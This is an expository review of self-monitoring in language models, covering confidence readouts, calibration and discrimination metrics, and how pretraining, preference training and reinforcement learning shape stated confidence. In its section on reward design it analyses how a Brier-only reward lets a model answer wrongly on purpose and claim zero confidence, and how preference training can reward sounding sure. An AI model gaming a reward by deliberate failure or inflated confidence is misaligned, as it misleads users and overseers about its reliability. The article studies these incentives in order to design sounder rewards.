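# Self-monitoring in language models, with and without a training objective

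## What self-monitoring means in a language model, and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which fragment should come next. Self-monitoring in such a model covers the information it carries or outputs about its own state, such as how likely its last answer is to be right, whether it has a fact stored, what drove a choice, or whether a long calculation has gone wrong. A self-monitoring signal is anything that carries this information, either in the text or in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces text. A system that answers four out of five questions correctly is far more useful if such a signal identifies the wrong answers.

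Developers train for some of these signals, while others appear in models that were not trained to assess themselves. How the two compare varies from signal to signal and has to be tested. Some of the vocabulary for discussing self-monitoring comes from the psychology of memory.

### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides mental processes into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as recalling a date, and the meta-level keeps a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an activity. For example, a student revising for an exam monitors when she judges that she now knows a definition, and exercises control when she turns the page because of that judgment.

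Either the judgment or the action can fail without the other. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49 per cent of the items. That figure alone does not show whether they misjudged their memories or judged them well and stopped studying anyway, so an experimenter has to measure the judgment and the action separately.

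In the same chapter, Nelson and Narens treat introspection as an imperfect instrument and ask where it is accurate and where it distorts. Early psychologists had trusted it as a view of the mind, much as early astronomers trusted whatever the telescope showed them. Nelson and Narens's approach also suits language models. When a model outputs "I am 90 per cent sure", we don't know how reliable that statement is until we check how often the model is right when it says so.

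*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the framework to 20 language models. The models had to keep or withdraw each answer they gave, and the main measure was the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 this gap averaged 39 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 scored 100 per cent on four of the tasks while withdrawing more than nine in ten answers. Five models kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. Cacioli calls this pattern consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring, since a model with no information about its errors would also keep everything. A large gap is good evidence that a model has such information, but a gap of zero is poor evidence that it has none.

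People who write about language models call most of this "metacognition", but they use the word loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition. Many papers mean only that a model rereads and revises its draft. Others mean that it judges its competence from its internal representations, that it believes it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true, or that it changes strategy when the task changes. These uses mix monitoring with control. "Self-monitoring signal" is a narrower term that doesn't require a view about minds. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) also leaves open whether models really monitor themselves or mimic people who do, and examines whether their confidence ratings predict performance.

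### The stages of training

Where a signal came from depends on what happened to the model before anyone measured it. The usual sequence, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, lay out for students, starts with pretraining. The model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of collected text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came. In symbols, training maximises

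$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $k$ is how far back the model can look. Nobody marks any answers at this stage. The product is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular habit of answering questions.

Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response, which teaches it to follow instructions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model has trained on, describes this process.

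Preference training comes next. People or another model compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, shifting its probabilities towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

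The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics and programming where a fixed program can check the result. The model attempts a problem, the checker returns a reward, such as +1 or −1, and training makes successful attempts more likely. One widely used algorithm samples several attempts at each problem and compares them. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer passes the check is a correctness-only reward.

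These distinctions are less clear in real training runs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full run, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion more, and a further stage on long documents. The version that reasons at length then went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The midtraining mix included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, so even the base model had been trained on the question-and-answer format. Commercial developers disclose much less, and their technical reports often leave out the data recipe altogether, as van Duijn and colleagues note.

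### Inherent, by-product and trained signals

A self-monitoring signal can have one of three origins. An inherent signal is present after pretraining, although no loss or reward targeted it. The standard example is the probability that a base model assigns to its own answer. Pretraining does optimise those probabilities, but as predictions of text, not as estimates of whether the answer is correct. A by-product signal appears during later training that has a different target. For example, if preference training for helpfulness leaves a model hedging on hard questions, the hedging is a by-product as long as nobody scored whether the model hedged on the right questions. A trained signal is one whose own accuracy was the target. For example, a developer might have the model output a percentage confidence with each answer and penalise it according to how far that percentage was from the outcome.

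Labeling self-monitoring as trained or as a by-product requires a reliable training record. If a model is fully documented, outsiders can look up which parts of its training affected which behaviors. When a closed model hedges in the right places, they usually cannot tell whether this is a by-product or something the developer trained for and did not mention.

Probes complicate the word "untrained" in a different way. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher fits to a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, stores the activations, labels each question by whether the model got it right, and fits the probe to predict the label. The model's weights never change, so "untrained" is accurate for the model. But the probe is trained on thousands of labeled examples, far more instruction in the model's accuracy than the model itself ever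 received.

A good probe therefore shows that someone can extract the information from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Liu and colleagues make this point about a probe that improved decisions on when to use external tools, since the improvement came from an outside intervention and not from the model. A probe may also pick up on something other than the model's state, such as the fact that chemistry questions are hard. The obvious check is to test the probe on subjects it was not fitted to.

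### Four ways to read a signal

Token probabilities are the most direct readout. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability the model gives to each option letter. For a free-form answer of $L$ tokens, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, takes the average log-probability per token,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}),$$

and is candid that this measures fluency as much as knowledge. An answer can score low merely because it is oddly worded. A variant called P(True), which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe, gets round part of the problem: the model answers, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the probability on "true" becomes the confidence. All of these need the weights, or a commercial interface that exposes the probabilities,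 and not every interface does.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires only the model's text output, but many samples of it. The researcher asks the same question ten or twenty times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Strictly, this measures output consistency, meaning how concentrated the answers are on one option. A model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time.

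The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it in the prompt, as a number or a sentence. This verbalised confidence tends to be coarse. Cacioli cites work in which more than 78 per cent of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. According to Steyvers and Peters, verbalised confidence also tends to separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do, which suggests that it leaves out some of what the model computes.

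A probe is the most demanding of the four readouts because it needs both the model's weights and a set of labelled questions, but it can detect information that never affects the output. When two studies reach different conclusions about how well the same model monitors itself, a difference in readout is the first explanation to check.

### Scoring confidence

Suppose the readout gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and someone has marked each answer right or wrong. We can then evaluate the confidence scores in two different ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 70 per cent of the answers given with confidence 0.7 are right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level.

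The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect the score.

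These measures can give very different results for the same set of answers. For example, two models might each answer six of ten questions correctly. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, while Model B assigns 0.95 to its correct answers and 0.85 to its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 6 right answers | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.85 |
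| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A's calibration error is zero because its only bin has confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B's confidence is off by 0.05 on the right answers and 0.85 on the wrong ones, so its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.85², or about 0.29. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

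Model A's confidence scores predict how many of the ten answers are right, but they don't show which ones to check. Model B's scores show exactly which ones to check, but they are a poor guide to how many are right, because every answer it scores at 0.85 is wrong, even though 0.85 looks like high confidence.

Model B's fault is also easier to repair than Model A's. A rule that turns 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0 makes Model B perfect on these questions, and would keep working wherever the separation held. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so no relabelling can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet Model A scores better than Model B on both calibration error and the Brier score. Another weakness of calibration error is that it depends on the bins. If they are 0.2 wide, all of Model B's answers fall into one bin with average confidence 0.91, and the error drops to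 0.31 with no change in the model.

### Correcting for skill at the task

AUROC also has a defect when used to compare models of different ability or tasks of different difficulty: a higher score may reflect better self-monitoring or only better performance. This is because a model judges its answer using mostly the same evidence it used to produce it. On an easy task with a few blatant failures, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost automatically. When the model is close to guessing, it has little evidence either for choosing an answer or for judging whether that answer is right.

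Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Take a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Let its hit rate be the share of positive reviews it labels positive, and its false-alarm rate the share of negative reviews it labels positive. Its skill is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

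where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent, $d'$ is about 2.

Meta-$d'$ measures how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the $d'$ an ideal observer would need to produce ratings that separate them equally well, if its confidence used all the evidence behind each decision. The M-ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means a quarter of the sensitivity available for the decision is lost in the confidence ratings. A value of 1 means nothing is lost. Values can exceed 1 when the confidence draws on something the answer did not, such as evidence that arrived after the decision.

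Correcting for task skill changes the conclusions. Servajean and Servajean tested three models on three two-choice tasks and found M-ratios from roughly 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5's AUROC varied across tasks with its skill, but its M-ratio did not differ significantly. They also compared DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judging sentiment with Mistral-Medium telling speech from writing. DeepSeek had the higher AUROC, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio.

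The M-ratio needs a task with two possible answers, but most questions people ask language models are not limited to two. Cacioli published M-ratios for open-ended trivia but withdrew them in a later version. Without a two-way choice to supply an independent $d'$, both halves of the ratio come from the same table of correctness against confidence, which forces it close to 1 whatever the model does. The replacement measures the fraction of uncertainty about correctness that is removed by knowing the confidence. Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1. Even on two-choice tasks, the M-ratio still depends partly on task performance, according to *Metacognitive Information Theory*, though *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found no alternative that was clearly better.

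All of these measures also depend on answers being marked correctly, which can't be taken for granted. The automatic marker in the earlier versions of Cacioli's trivia study missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's, mostly when the right name was part of a longer sentence. With a better marker, the model whose confidence had looked the most informative of four dropped to third.

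### Faithful calibration

So far, calibration has meant agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A second kind, which Liu and colleagues call faithful calibration, is agreement between the uncertainty a model expresses and its internal uncertainty, whether or not either matches the facts.

Calibration and faithfulness can diverge in both directions. A model that gives the same wrong answer in ten samples out of ten and expresses certainty is faithful but badly calibrated. Suppose instead that a model's samples agree only 60 per cent of the time on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right 95 per cent of the time. A stated confidence of 95 per cent would then be well calibrated but unfaithful, while 60 per cent would be faithful but underconfident. Calibration matters more for deciding whether to act on an answer, and faithfulness for finding out whether a model's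 reports about itself reflect its internal state. Faithfulness is also harder to measure, because the experimenter has to choose a proxy for internal uncertainty, usually repeated samples or token probabilities, and different proxies can give different results.

To credit a training objective with a self-monitoring signal, we need to know four things. The first is which signal is meant, including the readout and the metric, since Model B is either excellent or terrible depending on the column. The second is which training affected the signal, and whether that training scored the signal's accuracy or something else. The third is how good the signal was before that training, on the same questions and by the same measure. The fourth is whether the gain transfers to new questions, new subjects and tasks of a different form, because a model can improve its confidence estimates on a familiar test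 merely by learning which of the test's topics are hard.

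## What each training objective pays for

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its score on the objective. We can work out how an objective influences the model's reported confidence by finding which confidence level gets the best expected score. If the best level is always the true probability, the objective is a proper scoring rule. If every level gets the same expected score, the objective doesn't influence confidence, and the model's reported confidence is due to something else.

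### Next-token prediction

Cross-entropy, the pretraining loss, is the log-probability of the actual next token with its sign reversed. Suppose "yes" follows a certain passage in 70 per cent of cases and "no" in the other 30. A model that gives "yes" a probability of $q$ has an expected loss of

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q).$$

With natural logarithms this is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.61 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.76 at $q = 0.9$. The minimum lies at exactly 0.7. The same holds for any number of possible tokens, because if $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the model's, the expected loss equals

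$$H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and is zero only when the two match. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, so pretraining pushes token probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

Real models never reach that optimum, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that some calibration follows from a weaker condition. Consider the set of all strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the share of the model's own output that falls in this set differs from the share of the training text that does, then multiplying the probability of every string in the set by some constant, and rescaling so that everything sums to one, would lower the loss. The slope of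 the loss with respect to that constant is the difference between the shares. So a model at even a local minimum should have almost no gap, provided its architecture can make such a simple adjustment. This covers only one threshold, so it is a weaker property than a low calibration error. The paper also reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was not.

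### Why the sentence "I am 70% sure" is different

During pretraining, a model learns to predict "I am 70% sure" like any other text. The loss compares the model's prediction with the number the writer wrote, which described the writer's confidence in their own answer. A model could assign exactly the right probability to "70" coming next and still answer correctly far more or less often than 70% of the time.

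A model's probabilities can also reflect uncertainty that its replies don't express. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the attempts is good evidence that the model was guessing, but no single reply contains any sign of it.

Cross-entropy training makes it hard for a base model to avoid stating false facts. If a calibrated model has no information about someone's birthday, it spreads its probability over the whole year. Any sample from that distribution is a specific date, and almost always the wrong one. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like these, which follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear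 once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would produce no confident falsehoods, but it would predict text very poorly. The same loss can therefore produce both calibrated probabilities and confident falsehoods.

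### Calibration over whole answers

The total probability a model gives to all the strings that express the same answer is an intermediate case between a token probability and a sentence about confidence. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so their probabilities can be added together. The pretraining loss has no explicit term for this total, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the total should often be calibrated in base models.

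Suppose that on questions where a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could then reduce its loss by assigning less probability to every string with that meaning whenever their total is 70 per cent. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over answers if and only if no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They also argue that pretraining finds such easy improvements, but they prove only weaker versions of this claim and call the whole mechanism a conjecture. In this example the adjustment would reduce the loss by about 0.02 per question on the scale used above, so the mechanism works only if training is thorough enough to find small improvements.

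A language model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it must adjust its probabilities from the first token on. This requires it to estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris". The estimate requires information about the model's own tendencies, but not the correct answer. Under this theory, calibration should therefore appear where a model can predict its own answers from the question alone, but may fail otherwise.

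Nakkiran and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models that have gone through preference training or reinforcement learning may not be, because those stages don't use cross-entropy. Calibration may also fail when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because on a hard problem the model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

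They tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they drew 50 responses, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Over 650 experiments, the results mostly fitted the predictions:

- Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Accuracy made no visible difference to calibration.
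- Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO.
- Base models that reasoned at length about mathematics were underconfident. On grade-school problems the most common answer was almost always right, but it won with a weak plurality.

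They also tested the proposed cause directly. Using LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its frozen weights, they trained base models to output their own eventual answers straight from the question. Models that learned this easily were also better calibrated. The result is encouraging, but the test had 15 data points from one model family and one dataset. Most of the badly calibrated points were cases with written-out reasoning, so the correlation partly repeats the test of the third prediction. The smallest model answering in full sentences is a more informative case, because it did no reasoning but still had trouble predicting its own answers and was poorly calibrated.

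The theory assumes that questions resemble the pretraining text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on a test built from popular misconceptions, where the common answer is wrong. It covers calibration but not discrimination, and the paper does not address verbalised confidence.

### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, the score usually depends on whether an answer is right. If a correct answer scores one point and everything else, including "I don't know", scores zero, then any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

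They propose printing a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, so an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right would score −1 on average, and the model should abstain. With a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs one point and the same answer is worth 0.6. Since the instructions state the threshold, one model can do the best thing at every setting.

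The mathematics is sound, but it is about how best to take a test. Kalai and colleagues also argue, without an experiment, that such tests cause hallucination to persist after post-training. Whether the tests have this effect depends on how strongly developers optimise for leaderboards.

Reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward trains a model directly on whether its answers are correct. If the model also states a confidence $q$, its expected reward is still $p$, the probability that its answer is correct, so the reward provides no training signal for $q$.

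Rewarding only correctness makes repeated samples a worse guide to a model's uncertainty. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs A 70 per cent of the time, so the split between its samples reflects its uncertainty. But under a correctness-only reward, that mixture earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while always answering A earns 0.70. Training therefore favours a model whose samples all agree, even though they are wrong three times in ten. This is one possible cause of the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues saw. They also found post-trained models that were underconfident when reasoning through grade-school mathematics, so the collapse onto one answer is only a tendency.

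### Putting a price on stated confidence

The obvious remedy is to score the stated confidence too. The Brier penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. As the only reward, though, it has a loophole. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states a confidence of zero pays no penalty whatsoever, while an honest attempt at a difficult question always costs something.

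Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by paying for correctness and subtracting the Brier penalty. The expected reward becomes

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is still $q = p$, and the reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$. So the model gets the highest reward by picking the answer most likely to be right and reporting $p$ as its confidence. The table compares the three rewards on a question that a model would get right 70 per cent of the time if it tried.

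| What the model does | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Correctness minus Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, states 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Tries, states 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| Tries, states 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Answers wrongly on purpose, states 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward depends on correctness alone, the first three rows earn the same reward. When it depends on the Brier penalty alone, sabotage earns the highest reward. The honest attempt earns the highest reward only when the two are combined.

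Under this formula, the same gain in accuracy adds more reward when accuracy is already high. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the combined reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A correctness-only reward adds 0.10 in both cases. The combined reward therefore gives the model only a weak incentive to try on very difficult questions, where an honest attempt with a one-in-ten chance of being correct scores just 0.01 more than a deliberate mistake.

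The reward is also higher for models that discriminate between their right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of a test right. If it can't tell which answers are right, its best option is to state a confidence of 0.6 every time, for an average reward of 0.36. If it could tell perfectly, and stated 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, it would average 0.60. In general, a calibrated model's average reward is its accuracy squared plus the variance of its confidence. But a model that had only learned which topics are hard would also get part of this increase.

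### Why the score has to be bounded

The Brier score is one proper scoring rule among many. The logarithmic score, which pays $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is just as proper, and it is the same rule that works for pretraining. But it fails if we simply put it in place of the Brier penalty. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn

$$0.5 + \log 0.5 \approx -0.19,$$

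while a surely wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn exactly 0. In fact, an honest attempt beats deliberate failure only when its chance of being right is above roughly 65 per cent.

Damani and colleagues give the general condition. Let $\lambda$ be the reward for a correct answer and $S(q, c)$ the penalty for stating $q$ when the outcome is $c$. A more accurate answer is always worth at least as much as a less accurate one if

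$$S(q,1) - S(q,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } q.$$

With the Brier penalty, the left side is $1 - 2q$, which never exceeds 1, so one point for correctness is enough. With the logarithmic penalty, the left side is $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so no finite reward for correctness can satisfy the condition for every $q$.

How much the incentive to fail deliberately matters in practice depends on the reward weights. If a correct answer is worth 5 points, deliberate failure scores better than an honest attempt only when the attempt has less than about a 2 per cent chance of success. Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because the text determines which token is correct and the model can't choose an easier target.

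The same idea makes the logarithmic score usable in reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then treats the answer as fixed and trains only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. It clips the rescaled confidence just short of 0 and 1 so that the logarithm stays finite. Damani and colleagues count *Rewarding Doubt* among the methods that a model could exploit by answering wrongly on purpose, but it seems to avoid this because the reward doesn't train the choice of answer. For the same reason, the training gives the model no incentive to answer accurately.

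A reward for stated confidence need not depend on accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward faithful calibration. The model gives a confidence number with each sentence, and the reward depends on how well that number matches the agreement among the model's own samples. Faithfulness alone would reward certainty about a misconception that appears in every sample, so the full reward also includes smaller terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

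### Why preference training can reward sounding sure

Preference training compares whole responses, so it rewards wording as well as content. Suppose raters who can't check the facts compare two responses that give the same answer, one firm and one hedged. If they choose the firm one 60 times in 100, training makes firm wording more likely on every question of that kind, including the ones the model gets wrong, because the raters' choices don't depend on whether the answer is correct.

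Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite some evidence that this happens. Leng and colleagues found that standard reward models give higher scores to responses that express high confidence. Even a mild bias of this kind would distort an otherwise sound objective. Suppose a response earned the combined reward from the table plus a bonus of $0.2q$ for sounding sure. The best stated confidence would then be $p + 0.1$, so a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right would do best to claim 80 per cent. If the bonus were the only term involving $q$, the best stated confidence would always be 1.

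The fault comes from the preferences, not the algorithm. If raters checked the facts and marked down confident mistakes, their preferences would push training the other way. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe two deliberate attempts to do this. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer responses whose confidence fits their correctness. LACIE applies DPO to pairs chosen with a simulated listener, and favours responses that lead the listener to the right degree of trust. DPO can therefore teach a model to express confidence that fits its correctness, or damage that ability, depending on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones.

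### Does no objective mean no signal?

A reward that is the same for every stated confidence $q$ doesn't push $q$ in any direction. But $q$ still depends on the model's weights, which other training shaped, so it may still be useful even if nothing rewarded it.

Calibration over whole answers is the clearest example of self-monitoring without an explicit training objective, since it appears in base models, but on Nakkiran and colleagues' account the pretraining loss rewards it indirectly. A cleaner case would be a signal that no part of the objective rewards and that arises purely by generalisation. Stated confidence could be one. People hedge more about obscure matters than about familiar ones, and a model that imitates them would hedge more on obscure questions too. Those are often the questions it gets wrong, so its hedges would carry some information about its own errors without any training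 for that purpose.

The evidence that Damani and colleagues review is mixed. They cite Tian and colleagues, who found that after preference training, models' verbalised confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. That may be a low bar, because preference training can make those probabilities less well calibrated. They also cite two studies that found slow, introspective reasoning can improve calibration in reasoning models, though one of them also found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident. In Damani and colleagues' own experiments, prompting a model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty cut its calibration error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues describe the effect of post-training on these abilities as still unclear.

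A reward that ignores stated confidence doesn't preserve a good confidence signal. The weights that produce the stated confidence also produce the answers, so training on answers can shift the confidence up or down without affecting the reward. An objective that trains confidence directly can only draw on information the model has. If the model can't distinguish the right answers in a group from the wrong ones, the best confidence for all of them is the group's average accuracy. Further training on the same reward won't separate them unless the model first learns something that tells them apart.

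## Confidence in models never trained to report it

Pretraining teaches a model to assign accurate probabilities to tokens, but it doesn't directly train the model to judge its own answers. Any confidence signal in a base model is therefore a by-product of pretraining, and testing its reliability requires comparing it with answers graded for correctness.

Discussions of this topic usually start with two results from 2022 and 2023, though both are now dated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. It also reported that models could predict which questions they would be able to answer, but those models had been trained to do this, so that finding is about a trained signal.

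OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) includes a figure, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, showing that post-training worsened the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues later found a similar pattern in open models.

The GPT-4 figure shows a loss of calibration, which relabelling the confidence scores can repair if they still separate right answers from wrong ones. To check this, we need to measure discrimination in the same model before and after post-training.

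### One model before and after post-training

Cacioli's trivia study makes this comparison with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The base version and the instruction-tuned version answered the same 5,000 questions from a trivia collection, TriviaQA, and 3,000 from another set, Natural Questions. Confidence was the average log-probability per token, and the score was

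$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and $I$ is the part of it that the confidence removes.

An earlier version of the study used M-ratios. As Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, it found nearly identical d′ and meta-d′ in the two models, with a slightly lower M-ratio after post-training and the clearest drop in science. These are the scores that replaced the withdrawn M-ratios, with corrected marking:

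| Questions | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all | 0.300 | 0.263 |
| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 |
| History and politics | 0.297 | 0.244 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.314 |
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.331 | 0.345 |
| Sports | 0.269 | 0.350 |
| Natural Questions | 0.145 | 0.157 |

The science score is nearly half as high after post-training, so the most striking part of the original claim still holds. The other results are mixed. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the overall drop on TriviaQA just overlap, and the instruction-tuned model does better on sports, pop culture and Natural Questions. Marking errors could also explain some of the smaller differences. In a human check across seven models, 18.4 per cent of the answers that the corrected marker still rejected were right, and this share varied between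 models by a factor of 2.4.

The comparison also depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The scores above are for a temperature of 1.0. Between 0.3 and 1.0, the instruction-tuned model's score on TriviaQA varied by 0.016 and the base model's by 0.103. The base model's confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell. If 0.300 is the top of its range, its lowest score was about 0.20, below the instruction-tuned model's. One possible reason for this variation is that random sampling sometimes picks an improbable token, producing a wrong answer that is easy to spot from its low probability. Some of the base model's advantage would then come from detecting errors that sampling created.

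Both versions still had a useful signal. When Cacioli kept only the more probable half of each model's answers, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent for the base model and from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent for the instruction-tuned one. Even Gemma-2-9B, whose confidence was the least informative of the four models studied, rose from 62.7 to 80.1 per cent. So in this case post-training removed little of the signal's practical value, except perhaps in science.

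One pair of models isn't enough to establish a general rule. Post-training may also help develop metacognitive skills, since *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports that these skills differ between models of similar ability.

### Token probabilities against stated confidence

Many users see only a model's text, so they depend on the confidence stated there. Liu and colleagues' survey reports M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence taken from token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. This gap may not mean that stated confidence loses more of the available evidence, because the two ranges come from different studies of different models. The token-probability figures are for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters answering short questions, while the stated-confidence figures are for larger models, including GPT-5.2, answering questions on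 general knowledge, mathematics and popular misconceptions.

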